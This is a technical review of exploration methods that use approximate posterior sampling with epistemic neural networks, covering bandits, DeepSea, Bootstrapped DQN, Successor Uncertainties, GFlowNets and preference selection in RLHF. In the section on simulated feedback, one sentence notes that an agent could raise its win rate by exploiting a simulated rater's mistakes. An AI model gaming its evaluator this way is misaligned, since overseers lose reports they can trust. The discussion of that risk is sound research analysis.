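*The Neural Testbed* also compared prediction scores with regret. Its neural bandit has 1,000 actions, each a vector of 50 random normal numbers. A random network of the kind used in the testbed maps each vector to the probability that the action earns a reward of 1. The agent knows the vectors but not the network.

The agents all run Thompson sampling for 50,000 steps and differ only in the method that supplies the draws. The experiments include six of the seven methods from the testbed, leaving out Langevin sampling because it takes too much computation. They compare each method's total regret with its loss on the testbed's prediction problems, over ten random seeds.

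*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* repeated the experiment with 100 numbers describing each action and 30 seeds. It added the epinet to the comparison and dropped variational inference. Each agent kept only its latest 10,000 observations and took one training step after each new observation. The epinet had the lowest regret at every stage.

| | 2022 experiment | 2023 experiment |
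|---|---|---|
| Numbers describing each action | 50 | 100 |
| Methods compared | 6 | 6 |
| Methods with prior functions | 2 | 3 |
| Correlation of regret with joint loss | 0.69 (0.62 to 0.75) | 0.73 (0.65 to 0.81) |
| Correlation of regret with marginal loss | −0.12 (−0.34 to 0.09) | −0.01 (−0.23 to 0.21) |

The ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of repeated resampling. Methods with better joint predictions had lower regret, while marginal loss did not help predict regret. Taken at face value, the correlations imply that joint loss accounts for about half of the variation in regret. The 2022 researchers did not expect a perfect correlation, because results vary with the random seed and Thompson sampling itself also affects regret.

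When the researchers varied the network that generates the data, the methods' regrets stayed highly correlated, as their joint scores had.

### How much the correlations prove

The near-zero correlation between marginal loss and regret is partly due to the experiment's design. After tuning, the six methods in the 2022 bandit had average marginal losses between 0.128 and 0.130, and differences that small are hard to distinguish from the variation between seeds. For example, if the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.005, even a perfect relationship between a method's average marginal loss and its regret would produce a correlation of only about 0.14.

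The experiments hold marginal accuracy nearly constant, but regret differs widely, as expected if marginal accuracy is insufficient. Marginal accuracy still matters, because an agent with much worse marginal predictions would be wrong about which actions yield high rewards, but the experiments include no such agent.

The correlation with joint loss has a different weakness, its small sample of six methods. The narrow ranges in the table come from many seeds of the same six methods, so they don't show how well the relationship would hold for a seventh. With six independent points, a correlation must exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Noise between seeds probably lowers the reported correlations of 0.69 and 0.73, so the correlation between the methods' averages may be higher. Still, both experiments come from the same DeepMind team, and the second reused much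 of the first one's code and most of its methods.

Prior functions are a more serious problem. In the 2022 experiment, the two methods that use them, the hypermodel and the ensemble with prior functions, have much lower joint losses than the other four. A variable that records only whether a method has a prior function has a correlation of 0.98 with the six joint losses, so anything else that prior functions improve would appear to depend on joint prediction.

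Prior functions plausibly improve both joint predictions and exploration by making the draws disagree where data are missing, so better joint predictions should accompany better exploration. The wheel bandit results also suggest this. But the prior functions resembled the hidden reward function, as they resembled the true networks on the testbed, and the experiments can't separate the benefit of that resemblance from the value of joint accuracy in general.

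Langevin sampling would have been the most informative method to include, because it had the best joint loss on the testbed without any added prior function. If it also had low regret, joint accuracy would explain low regret better than prior functions do. There is a hint of this in the Showdown, where a related sampler did far better on the hard versions of the wheel than the greedy network, dropout or the ensemble. But on the real datasets, that sampler was no better than the greedy network until it was tuned.

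The prediction scores come from the testbed's two-dimensional problems with fixed training sets, whereas the bandit has 50 or 100 dimensions and the agent collects its own data. The finding is more impressive because scores from one setting predict regret in the other, but nobody measured the joint predictions the agents used to choose their actions.

The neural bandit probably provides little evidence about the effect of dependence in the draw. Random vectors of 50 or 100 numbers are almost uncorrelated, so before any data the drawn values of two actions are nearly independent. Dependence matters much more when the agent updates. If rewards depended on a weighted sum of the 50 numbers, accurate results for 50 actions would determine the values of all 1,000. Every agent in the experiment shares information in this way, because each uses a single network for all actions. To isolate the effect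 of the draw, one could compare the regret of an epinet agent that uses a separate random index for each action with that of an agent that uses one index for all actions.

### Drawing an outcome instead of a mean reward

Mittal and colleagues came closer to a controlled test by changing how an agent uses a sequence model's predictions. One version acts on the prediction of a single next outcome, and the other acts on long simulated runs of outcomes. The version using long runs was up to 60% more efficient in bandits. In active learning, where the model chooses which examples to label, it needed as little as a tenth of the data to reach the same accuracy. This compares marginal predictions (a) with the posterior over an action's mean (b), so it doesn't involve dependence between actions.

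The same mistake can occur without random draws. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) used a language model's predictions in a bandit with five buttons, each giving a reward of 0 or 1. The agent added an uncertainty bonus to each button's predicted reward and pressed the button with the highest total. The bonus was based on either the epistemic variance alone or the total variance, which includes noise. A reward that is 1 with probability p has noise variance p × (1 − p), which falls as p rises above one half. Suppose p is 0.9 for one button and 0.6 for another, and the bonus is five times the total variance. Even when the agent knows both probabilities exactly, the totals are 0.9 + 0.45 = 1.35 and 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8, so it keeps pressing the worse button. With epistemic variance alone, both bonuses would be zero.

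Some recent neural agents deliberately draw noisy outcomes. *Scalable Generalized Bayesian Online Neural Network Training for Sequential Decision Making* (2025) develops martingale posterior networks, which define uncertainty by a prediction of the next outcome and need no prior or likelihood over the weights. The main version, HiLoFi, keeps a full covariance matrix for the last layer's weights and a compressed one for the rest. It updates both once after each observation and stores no past data. The compressed matrix treats most directions among the weights as certain, so it doesn't define a proper distribution over them, but the distribution over the next outcome is still proper. The variance of that distribution is the sum of the variances from the last layer's uncertainty, the other layers' uncertainty and the noise.

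For Thompson sampling, the agent draws one outcome for each action from this prediction, noise included, and takes the action with the largest outcome. Mittal and colleagues proved that regret can be linear under this procedure. But HiLoFi and its two variants earned the most reward in a bandit where the agent sees a handwritten digit, guesses which digit it is, and learns only whether the guess was right.

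The noise matters little there because a guess about a clear digit is almost always right or almost always wrong. If an agent gives the correct digit a probability of 0.99 and another digit 0.01, the noise in each draw has a standard deviation of only 0.1, and the agent practically never picks the wrong digit. With two ads whose click rates are 7% and 5%, normal draws with the corresponding noise would favor the worse ad 48% of the time, even after the agent had learned both rates exactly.

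The digit experiment also has a control, where the agents learned the true digit after every image and their accuracy showed no clear difference. When they learned only whether their own guess was right, their total reward differed. This independently supports the finding that methods with similar marginal accuracy can perform very differently in a bandit. However, the methods also train their networks differently, so the gap doesn't come from the quality of the posterior alone.

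HiLoFi also had the highest average daily reward on a video recommendation dataset in which users' behavior changed over time, and it was the second fastest agent. The other agents also acted on sampled outcomes, so the comparison doesn't show how much the noise in those samples reduced reward. Exploration that never stops may also be less harmful when the best video keeps changing.

In a third set of tests, the agents searched for the maximum of an unknown function with 2 to 200 inputs. The researchers set the noise to zero where they could and drew a whole function, object (c), before choosing each point to try. HiLoFi ran faster and found better points than all but two competitors. A variational method that retrained on all the data at every step found better points but took longer, and a simplified version of HiLoFi ran faster but did worse.

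PFN-TS avoids the noise problem by estimating the variance of the mean reward, but it still draws each action's reward separately, ignoring the dependence between actions. Tan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a fully Bayesian agent would draw the rewards jointly when the network processes all the actions' data together. Their regret bound is the regret of exact Thompson sampling plus a penalty for the difference between PFN-TS's draws and exact ones. Separate draws add to that penalty only if they change how often the agent picks each action.

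## Reinforcement-learning experiments

Unlike in a bandit, an action in reinforcement learning affects which choices come next, so an agent may have to make many moves in the right order before it learns anything useful. Drawing each action's value separately did little harm in several of the bandit analyses, but on some reinforcement-learning problems it makes learning practically impossible.

An agent's state is its current situation, such as the position of the pieces in a game. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as one game, and the agent learns over many episodes. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The value of an action in a state is the expected total reward from taking that action and then following a given policy, and a value function gives this number for every state and action. Under the best policy, an action's value equals its immediate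 reward plus the value of the best action in the next state. For example, a move that earns no immediate reward but leads to a state where the best action has a value of 0.8 also has a value of 0.8.

In posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL), a form of Thompson sampling, an agent draws a whole environment from its posterior, computes the best policy for it, and follows that policy for one episode. Computing the best policy takes too long in large problems, so an agent can instead draw a value function directly and take the action with the highest drawn value in each state.

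### A reward at the end of a chain

The standard test is a chain of moves that an agent must get right from start to finish. In the version that Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer used, now known as DeepSea, the agent starts in the top left corner of a grid with N rows and N columns. It drops one row at each step and moves left or right. Each move right gives a reward of −0.01/N, except in the rightmost column, where it gives 1. The best policy moves right every time and earns 0.99 in total, while every other policy earns zero or less. The action that moves the agent right varies at random from square to square, so repeating one action doesn't work.

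An agent that moves at random reaches the reward with probability 2^−N, or about one episode in a million for N = 20 and one in 10^15 for N = 50. A greedy agent does even worse, because it soon learns that moving right carries a penalty that moving left does not.

Suppose the agent knows everything about the grid except whether the reward in the far corner is 1 or 0, which it considers equally likely. If it draws a reward of 1, moving right is best at every square on the path to the corner, and otherwise moving left is best. An agent that draws once per episode has a one-half chance of going to the corner in each episode, so it learns the reward after two episodes on average, whatever the size of the grid. An agent that draws again at each step needs N favorable draws in a row to get there, so it reaches the corner no more often than an agent that moves at random.

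*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) uses the term deep exploration for exploration that an agent directs over several time steps. The first move to the right gives the agent no reward or information, so it is only worth making as part of a plan to reach the corner.

An agent could also keep its draw for the whole episode but draw the values at each square independently. It never visits a square twice in one episode, so this has the same effect as making a new draw at each step. The distribution of values at each square is correct, but the agent lacks the dependence between squares, object (c). A test of the joint prediction for the values of moving right at all 20 squares of a path would show this clearly, because those values are either all high or all low. Treating them as independent gives a KL divergence of 13 nats from the correct prediction,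 compared with only 0.69 for a test on two of the squares.

In the bandit where many risky actions shared one mean, separate draws made the agent explore too much, and the results it collected soon corrected this. On the chain, separate draws instead keep the agent away from the only informative square, so it never collects the data that would correct its mistake.

### Why separate uncertainty for each state fails

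Janz, Hron and colleagues (2018), in *Successor Uncertainties*, prove a general version of this. Suppose an agent draws the value of every action in every state independently from a symmetric distribution, and the distributions for the actions in any one state have the same center. Then the agent follows any given sequence of L actions with probability at most 2^−L.

The proof uses the symmetry of the draws. Reflecting all the drawn values in a state about their center turns every draw in which an action is best into one in which it is worst, so these two events have the same probability. They can't both happen, so each has probability at most 1/2. Draws in different states are independent, so the probabilities multiply across states.

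This argument doesn't depend on the widths of the distributions, which an earlier line of work had tried to get right. That work's uncertainty Bellman equation gives each action's value the variance implied by the uncertainty about its reward and the next state, a property called propagation of uncertainty. Janz and colleagues show that this property isn't sufficient for posterior sampling. It isn't necessary either, because the agent's behavior depends only on which action has the highest value in each draw. Doubling every drawn value makes all the variances four times too large without changing the agent's actions.

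The symmetry condition excludes agents whose initial value estimates are higher than any return they could earn, because visiting a state lowers its estimated value and makes unvisited states look better. With neural networks, however, training on visited states also changes the estimates for unvisited ones, so this initial optimism can disappear quickly.

The Successor Uncertainties algorithm makes the draws of action values depend on each other in the right way. It describes each state and action by a list of features, models the expected reward as a weighted sum of them, and uses Bayesian linear regression to get a posterior over the weights. The network also learns the total amount of each feature the agent can expect to encounter later, and an action's value is the sum of these totals under the same weights. One draw of the weights therefore fixes the value of every action in every state.

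Suppose the agent has passed through the first ten states of a chain many times and knows that their rewards are zero. The value of continuing from any of these states then depends on the same unknown rewards further along. If the agent draws a sample in which those rewards are positive, continuing has the higher sampled value at all ten states, so the agent goes straight back to the furthest point it has reached.

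Janz and colleagues tested this on a tree in which the agent must move up L times in a row, with the effects of the two actions randomized at each state. An agent based on the uncertainty Bellman equation did no better than random moves, as the theorem predicts. Neither did an agent using last-layer regression, even though its draws are dependent across states because it uses the same regression weights for an action everywhere. So dependence between states isn't enough unless it comes from earlier states leading to later ones. Successor Uncertainties and an ensemble of value networks both solved large trees, but the ensemble needed about 25 times as much computation to come close to the performance of Successor Uncertainties.

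In earlier studies, last-layer regression had solved similar-looking problems in which the same action was correct in every state. A network with a single positive feature solves a tree of this kind, whatever its size, in a median of one episode. It ranks either "up" or "down" higher in every state, with equal probability, so it can succeed without distinguishing between states. Janz and colleagues conclude that such problems are poor tests of exploration.

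On the randomized chain, their learning time grew roughly as N^2.5, compared with N^3 for the ensemble with prior functions. Their fitted curve gives about 2,000 episodes for a chain of length 50.

### From noisy rewards to Bootstrapped DQN

Sampling value functions predates the neural versions. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) notes that an earlier algorithm for small problems also sampled random values but resampled them at every step, and so did not explore deeply. The paper's own method, randomized least-squares value iteration, aims to sample approximately from the posterior over the optimal value function.

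In a small problem, where the agent can store a number for each state and action, the procedure is as follows.

1. At the start of an episode, estimate the rewards and the effects of each action from past data.
2. Add random noise to the estimated reward of every action in every state, with more noise where there are fewer data.
3. Compute the values backward from the last step of the episode.
4. Take the action with the highest value in each state until the episode ends.

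Although the noise in step 2 is independent for each state and action, the values are dependent because step 3 carries the noise at a late state into the value of every earlier state that leads to it. An agent can therefore represent its uncertainty about each part of its environment separately and still get the consistent values it needs, as long as it draws the rewards and computes the values from them instead of drawing each value separately.

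*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* compares the method with an optimistic algorithm that adds a bonus instead of noise in step 2. The two algorithms' proofs are also related. *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2019) derives a regret bound by showing that each drawn value function has a significant probability of being optimistic. The same kind of argument works for linear ensembles, and it doesn't require the draws to match the true posterior.

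Bootstrapped DQN applied the idea to neural networks. It builds on the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard method that trains a network to output the value of each action. Osband, Blundell and colleagues gave the network a shared body and several output heads, each with its own estimate of the values. The agent picks one head at random at the start of each episode and follows it until the end. Each head learns from its own estimate of the next state's value rather than an average across heads, so it remains a consistent value function.

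The chain experiment compared Bootstrapped DQN with Thompson DQN, which had the same heads and training but picked a new head at every step. Both agents therefore had the same kind of approximate posterior and differed only in how long they kept a draw. Thompson DQN failed on long chains, as did ordinary DQN and an agent that followed the heads' combined policy. Only Bootstrapped DQN learned in a time that grew moderately with the chain's length. The comparison shows that keeping the draw matters, although the heads may not have learned much about individual states, because each action had the same meaning throughout the chain.

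Bootstrapped DQN relied on random starting weights to make its heads disagree, and Osband, Blundell and colleagues warned that this would not work in every situation. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer confirmed this in 2018 by training ensembles of 20 small networks on randomized chains with N from 5 to 60, for up to 500,000 episodes. Plain ensembles and ensembles with weights pulled towards random starting values did much better than random exploration but failed on the longer chains, which only the ensemble with added prior functions kept solving.

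The agent can explore the whole path as long as, whenever it reaches a new square, at least one of the 20 members values going further highly enough to outweigh the small penalty. When the agent follows that member, it returns to the new square and moves on from there, so the explored region grows a little at a time. No single prior function has to favor moving right at all 60 squares, which a random function has a negligible chance of doing.

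### ENN-DQN

*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* generalizes Bootstrapped DQN to ENN-DQN, an algorithm that works with any epistemic neural network. The network takes a state s and an index z and outputs a value for each action, so each index defines a value function.

1. At the start of an episode, draw an index z.
2. In each state, take the action with the highest value under z.
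3. Store the state, action, reward and next state in a buffer of recent experience.
4. Train the network on a random batch from the buffer, using a batch of freshly drawn indices.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the same z until the episode ends.

In step 4, the loss for one stored move and one index is the squared temporal-difference error,

(f(s, z)_a − r − γ × max over a′ of f_target(s′, z)_a′)².

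Here f(s, z)_a is the value of the action taken, r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and γ = 0.99 is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count slightly less. The target network f_target is an older copy of the network, which the agent updates from time to time to keep training stable.

For example, suppose a move earns no reward, and the best value in the next state is 0.8 under one index and −0.2 under another. Training pulls the move's value towards 0.79 under the first index and −0.20 under the second. The disagreement about the next state passes back to the current one only because both sides of the loss use the same index. A network with a good joint prediction across states can support deep exploration only if the agent trains and acts with one index at a time.

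### Results on bsuite

The paper tested ENN-DQN on bsuite, the Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning, a collection of small tasks that test separate abilities, including exploration, memory, coping with noise, and working out which of many earlier actions led to a reward. Each experiment gives a score between 0 and 1. Reinforcement-learning researchers designed these tasks, whereas the neural bandit's problems come from random networks that resemble the agents' prior functions.

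The agents used the settings tuned on the Neural Testbed, apart from a few choices the researchers made for bsuite. The bsuite epinet had a single hidden layer of 50 units and an index of only two numbers. The methods differed most on DeepSea, one of the tasks. The table summarizes their performance on the exploration tasks.

| Method | Prior function | Exploration tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | No | Extremely poor |
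| Ensemble | No | Similar to the single network |
| Dropout | No | Similar to the single network |
| Hypermodel | Yes | Better, but failed on the hardest tasks |
| Ensemble with prior functions | Yes | Consistently solved large DeepSea grids |
| Epinet | Yes | Consistently solved large DeepSea grids |

All six methods kept the same draw for a whole episode, so keeping the draw isn't enough if every draw predicts no reward, as in a plain ensemble.

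Averaged over bsuite, the epinet scored about as well as the large ensemble with prior functions while using orders of magnitude less computation. Methods with better joint predictions on the Neural Testbed also tended to score higher on bsuite. Marginal accuracy showed no strong relationship with bsuite scores.

The correlation has the same weaknesses as the one in the neural bandit, because it rests on the same six methods, three of them with prior functions. The hypermodel provides some evidence that more than the prior function is involved, though it is only one method. It has a prior function, but it made worse joint predictions on the Neural Testbed than the ensemble with prior functions, and it also explored less well. Deep exploration needs the dependence between values at different squares of DeepSea, and nobody measured how accurately these agents predicted those values jointly.

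According to the supplement to the 2023 paper, the epinet was less robust than the other methods to changes in the scale of the problem, and its performance depended somewhat on the size of its prior function. For example, if an agent's prior functions vary by about 1 and a task gives rewards of 1,000, the variation is too small to make the agent explore once it has found a mediocre reward. The researchers tried to reduce the problem by running a random policy for 100 steps and rescaling the prior functions to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the states it visited. This standardizes the prior functions' output but doesn't match it to the size of the rewards, which the agent may not have seen yet.

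### Larger problems

DeepSea requires deep exploration but is otherwise simple. The agent can reach only 1,275 squares in a grid with N = 50, and Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer acknowledge that an algorithm with a table of values might do as well as a neural network on such a problem. They therefore also tested a task in which the agent must swing a pole upright and balance it on a moving cart. The agent is penalized for moving the cart and rewarded only when the pole is upright and centered. The state consists of continuous measurements, so a table is impractical. Only the ensemble with prior functions ever earned a positive total reward, while a plain ensemble, ordinary DQN and a strong algorithm for continuous control all failed.

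The same researchers varied the size of the prior functions on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which hundreds of steps can pass between rewards. The size strongly affected whether the agent made progress, though they ran only three seeds per setting.

Results over the standard set of 49 Atari games are less informative about exploration. Bootstrapped DQN reached human-level scores 30% faster than DQN on average, but its best scores were about the same. Osband, Blundell and colleagues note that small rewards in many of these games lead towards good play, so random exploration works well enough. They also found that giving every head all the data worked as well as giving each a random part of it, which makes the method an ordinary ensemble with a shared body.

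Successor Uncertainties beat Bootstrapped DQN on 36 of the 49 games, with a median score of 2.09 times the human level, compared with 1.60 for Bootstrapped DQN. But it scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent based on the uncertainty Bellman equation scored 499. On Venture, another game with few rewards, Successor Uncertainties scored 1,422 and the other agent scored slightly below zero. An algorithm that provably fails on the chain can therefore beat one that succeeds there, at least when neither makes much progress in the game. On most games, the two agents' scores may differ more because of how well their networks learn than because of how they explore.

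### Is there a posterior to match?

In a bandit, the agent observes rewards, and the posterior follows from those rewards, the prior and the noise model. In temporal-difference learning, the agent doesn't observe values directly, and the target for one state depends on the network's own estimate of the next state's value. These targets change during training, so the agent isn't performing a Bayesian update on a fixed set of observations.

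Some researchers assume that temporal-difference errors follow a normal distribution, give the network's weights a normal prior, and sample weights from the resulting posterior. They hope that a better sampler will give a better agent. In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) found the opposite of what this approach predicts.

The researchers ran ten sampling chains in parallel on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, and on DeepSea. They cooled the posterior by raising its density to the power 1/T, where T is a temperature below 1. For a normal distribution, this multiplies the variance by T, so T = 0.1 cuts the standard deviation to about a third. Lower temperatures improved performance, even on the game for which they had tuned the agent at T = 1, although cooling a correct posterior should make the agent worse. At T = 0 the chains search for the most probable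 weights instead of sampling, which makes the agent an ordinary ensemble. That ensemble did better than the posterior even on DeepSea, where underestimating uncertainty ought to hurt most.

DeepSea is a less decisive test than it seems, because the agent kept each draw for one batch of training steps rather than a whole episode and had no added prior functions. The MinAtar result is better evidence that the assumed posterior was wrong.

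Van der Vaart and colleagues traced part of the problem to the prior. They trained ordinary agents on 18 tasks and found that the weights of a hidden layer had more extreme values than a normal distribution would predict. A Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, fitted much better. Replacing the normal prior with a Laplace prior of the same width improved the agent with no further tuning. A prior fitted to weights from other tasks improved the agent further, and on three of the games it nearly matched the cooled agent. Neither change had much effect at T = 0, so the better priors seem to have improved the draws and not just the average predictions.

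The assumption that temporal-difference errors are normally distributed was also wrong. Statistical tests rejected it on all 19 tasks, and the errors had a different shape on each. When van der Vaart and colleagues gave the agent the true error distribution for each game, taken from an agent already trained on it, sampling weights beat using the most probable weights on every game except one, where the agent learned nothing. But these agents did much worse than those with only an improved prior, probably because the sharply peaked error distribution made training difficult.

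A sampler can therefore reproduce its target posterior accurately and still give an agent poor draws if the prior is wrong. This is consistent with the claim about joint predictions, because Wen and colleagues measure accuracy against inference with the correct prior. Joint log-loss on real outcomes would also penalize a wrong prior, but a measure of how closely the sampler matches its target would not.

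A proper Bayesian update over values is possible in tiny problems. *Bayesian learning for the stochastic shortest path problem* (2026) computes the posterior over the best values and policies on DeepSea grids of depth 3 and 5, either exactly or by Monte Carlo sampling. When the method's tolerance setting is small, the posterior quickly settles on the best policies. At 0.1 or more, the agent keeps choosing worse policies even after it has complete data. This resembles the analysis of Phan and colleagues, where regret keeps growing because the approximation error stays constant.

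A random draw also needs some prior source of optimism. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) puts the prior on the data instead of the weights. Its agent uses a single network and mixes real experience with imaginary transitions, whose states, actions, rewards and next states are generated at random without knowledge of the task. It explores grids up to N = 50. The imaginary transitions were essential, as prior functions were for ensembles.

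### Exploring with bonuses instead of draws

The theorem of Janz and colleagues applies to agents that act on random draws, not to agents that add a bonus for uncertainty and choose the action with the highest total, as upper-confidence methods do in bandits. If the reward at the corner of the grid may be 1 or 0, an optimistic agent assumes that it is 1 and goes there in its first episode, faster than Thompson sampling. To do this, it has to propagate the uncertainty bonus from the corner back to the earlier squares, which posterior sampling doesn't need to do.

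The bonus is often based on how few times the agent has visited a state. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer found that such methods scaled much worse than their ensemble on the chain, even with exact counts. They also object that a count measures how unfamiliar a state looks, which may have little to do with whether visiting it would change the agent's choice of action. If a game displays a running clock, every screen is new, so the agent keeps receiving the bonus. Value functions that disagree only where rewards are uncertain avoid this problem if they have learned to ignore the clock.

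Recent methods have narrowed or closed the gap on the small problems. *Delightful Exploration* (2026) tests an agent that never samples an environment. It plans with the average of its posterior and explores where the approximate expected improvement is large enough. The paper reports that this agent matched or beat PSRL on every DeepSea size tested, over 1,000 episodes or steps of learning, with the same posterior and planning code. Deep exploration therefore doesn't require Thompson sampling, though this agent does compute the improvement from a full posterior.

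*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) applies optimism to neural value functions. To test exploration separately from the pursuit of reward, it removes the rewards from a 50 × 50 DeepSea, two-dimensional mazes and a simulated running robot, and counts the different states the agent visits. On DeepSea, the agent gets 500,000 steps, or 10,000 episodes. This count measures exploration more directly than total reward, which can be low either because the agent explored too little or because it failed to learn from what it found. Joint-prediction methods could be evaluated the same way.

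### Epinets in GFlowNets

A generative flow network (GFlowNet) builds an object, such as a molecule, step by step and learns to produce each object with probability proportional to its reward. The aim is to produce a varied set of good objects rather than a single best one. GFlowNets often settle on the first good region they find, so they also need to explore.

*Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks* (Muhammad and Lahlou, 2025) adds an epinet to the network that chooses each step. In one test, an 8 × 8 grid had high rewards near its four corners and almost none elsewhere. The versions with an epinet found all four regions within 100,000 attempts, while the standard version found mainly those near its starting point. An ensemble of last layers, which uses one member for each attempt, also did worse than the epinet.

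The gains shrank on harder grids. On a 16 × 16 grid with a tight budget, the plain epinet did about as badly as the standard version. The best version's error was only 10% lower than the standard version's on 64 × 64 grids and 6% lower on 128 × 128 grids.

They also trained a small language model to write strings of correctly balanced parentheses and counted the distinct valid strings in 16,000 samples.

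| Length | Possible valid strings | Found without an epinet | Found with an epinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,430 | 207 | 260 |
| 24 | 208,012 | 189 | 216 |
| 32 | 35,357,670 | 120 | 135 |

The improvement falls from 26% to about 13% as the strings get longer, and the table doesn't show how much the results vary between runs. Even at length 16, the model with an epinet found fewer than a fifth of the possible strings.

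Muhammad and Lahlou attribute the gains to better joint predictions, but they didn't measure joint predictions. The plain epinet draws one index and keeps it for the whole episode, as ENN-DQN does. The enhanced version, which explored best, replaces the prior function's output with that of a randomly chosen network, and the published pseudocode chooses this network again at every step. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, the enhanced version's advantage probably came from extra randomness, not from deep exploration.

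## Trials in language-model training and recommender systems

Companies that train chatbots or recommend videos face bandit problems with huge numbers of actions, and each observation costs money or tries a user's patience. Several groups have tried approximate posterior sampling on these problems, using simulated raters for language models and live traffic for recommenders. Few measured joint predictions, so the strength of each trial's evidence depends mostly on its control group.

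### Choosing which answers to compare

Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model, a network that scores answers, learns to predict these choices. Training then pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers. The two answers being compared are usually sampled at random from the language model, which is known as passive exploration.

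*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* tested whether choosing pairs of answers deliberately reduces the number of comparisons an agent needs. For each prompt, Google's Gemini Nano generated 100 candidate answers, a selection rule picked two, and a simulated rater chose between them. The agent updated its reward model after every 32 comparisons.

The researchers used two kinds of reward model. The point-estimate model was one small network that took Gemini Nano's last-layer features as input. The epistemic neural network was an ensemble of ten such networks, and training pulled each towards its own random starting weights. They did not test an epinet.

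| Selection rule | Reward model | How it picks the two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | None | At random |
| Boltzmann | Point estimate | At random, favoring high scores |
| Infomax | Ensemble | The pair whose outcome the networks disagree about most |
| Double Thompson sampling | Ensemble | The favorite answers of two randomly drawn networks |

Double Thompson sampling works as follows.

1. Pick one of the ten networks at random and take the answer it scores highest.
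2. Pick a network at random again and take its highest-scoring answer.
3. If the two answers are the same, repeat step 2. After 30 failed attempts, pick the second answer at random.
4. Show the rater both answers, and train the networks on the choice.

Suppose six of the networks favor answer A, three favor B and one favors C. The rater then compares A with B 71% of the time, and the other 29% of comparisons include C. An answer that no network favors appears only if the agent stops searching before it finds a second favorite.

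Each network scores all 100 candidates, so one draw includes the dependence between answers, object (c). This dependence matters because raters compare answers. Suppose two answers differ only in wording, and the agent doesn't know whether raters will like them. If each score has a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.95, the variance of their difference is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.95 = 0.1. If the agent drew the two scores independently, the variance would be 2, and infomax would waste comparisons on pairs of answers with the same meaning.

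### The saving and the joint losses

The researchers measured performance by the agent's win rate against ordinary Gemini Nano answers. For each of 2,048 new prompts, the agent picked the answer its reward model scored highest among 100 candidates, and the simulated rater compared it with Gemini Nano's answer. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match the win rate that passive exploration reached after 30,000. The advantage appeared to grow with the amount of feedback.

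Boltzmann exploration was the best of the rules that used a point estimate, but fell well short of double Thompson sampling. Infomax did very well early on and then dropped far behind. The researchers suggest that it kept refining scores for answers already identified as poor.

After 40,000 comparisons, the point estimate and the ensemble had similar marginal losses, but the ensemble had a much lower joint loss under dyadic sampling. Network size probably doesn't explain the difference, because widening the point-estimate network from 128 to as many as 2,048 units per layer didn't substantially improve its performance.

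This matches the pattern in the neural bandits, but it doesn't isolate the quality of joint predictions. There are only two reward models to compare, and the agents that used them also followed different selection rules. The rule matters a lot, since infomax and double Thompson sampling got very different results with the same kind of ensemble. A cleaner test would run double Thompson sampling with several reward models that differ in joint loss. The closest experiment in the study varied the size of the ensemble. Win rates rose with more networks and leveled off at about ten, but the experiment didn't measure joint losses.

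### What simulated feedback can show

The simulated rater was a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro model and trained on human choices. It gives the two answers scores R₁ and R₂ and, following the Bradley–Terry model, picks the first with probability e^R₁/(e^R₁ + e^R₂). It agreed with people on about 75% of held-out comparisons. Given the same pair twice, it makes the same choice 62% of the time on average, about as often as two random members of a crowd that splits three to one would agree.

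With a simulated rater, researchers can run every selection rule against identical preferences, repeat the experiment with different random seeds, and score predictions against known probabilities instead of a single recorded choice. But they can't learn from it whether human preferences have the same structure as the simulated ones. The Bradley–Terry model gives every answer a single score, so it can't represent a group of people who tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Because the same simulator is used for training and evaluation, an agent that learns to exploit the simulator's mistakes gets a higher win rate.

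If real raters disagree more than the simulated ones, every method needs more comparisons, and the saving could be larger or smaller.

### Training the language model at the same time

The experiments above kept the language model fixed, so the agent could only pick the best of the answers Gemini Nano generated. In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) also trained the language model after each batch of comparisons. They tested models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on a summarization task, with another reward model as the rater. Their agent chose the first answer by Thompson sampling with an ensemble. For the second, it chose the answer whose predicted comparison with the first varied most across the ensemble. The agent needed only a half to a fifth as many comparisons to reach the same win rates as random pairs.

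One test is better controlled than the comparison with Boltzmann exploration. Two agents had the same kind of ensemble and trained the same components, but one compared random pairs and the other chose pairs by uncertainty. The second agent did better, which shows that choosing pairs by uncertainty beats choosing them at random, but not that better joint predictions lead to better choices.

Liu and colleagues also compared three selection rules. Double Thompson sampling showed raters the best answers during learning, but it improved the final model more slowly than their mixed rule or a rule that selected answers only for uncertainty. Two good answers tend to be similar, so the language model learns little from comparing them. Double Thompson sampling therefore suits a chatbot that collects feedback from its users, while a company that pays annotators can show them worse answers to improve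 the model faster.

When Liu and colleagues replaced the rater with GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, their agent still performed best, but the results for two competing methods reversed. The one that had done well with the smallest model now did worse than random pairs, and the other did better than random pairs. Rankings of exploration methods can therefore depend on the simulator.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these experiments in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained Gemma, a Google model with nine billion parameters, on up to 200,000 simulated choices. Their reward model is an ensemble of 100 small networks with prior functions. For each prompt, the language model generates 16 answers, and the agent compares the pair whose predicted preference has the highest variance, as infomax does.

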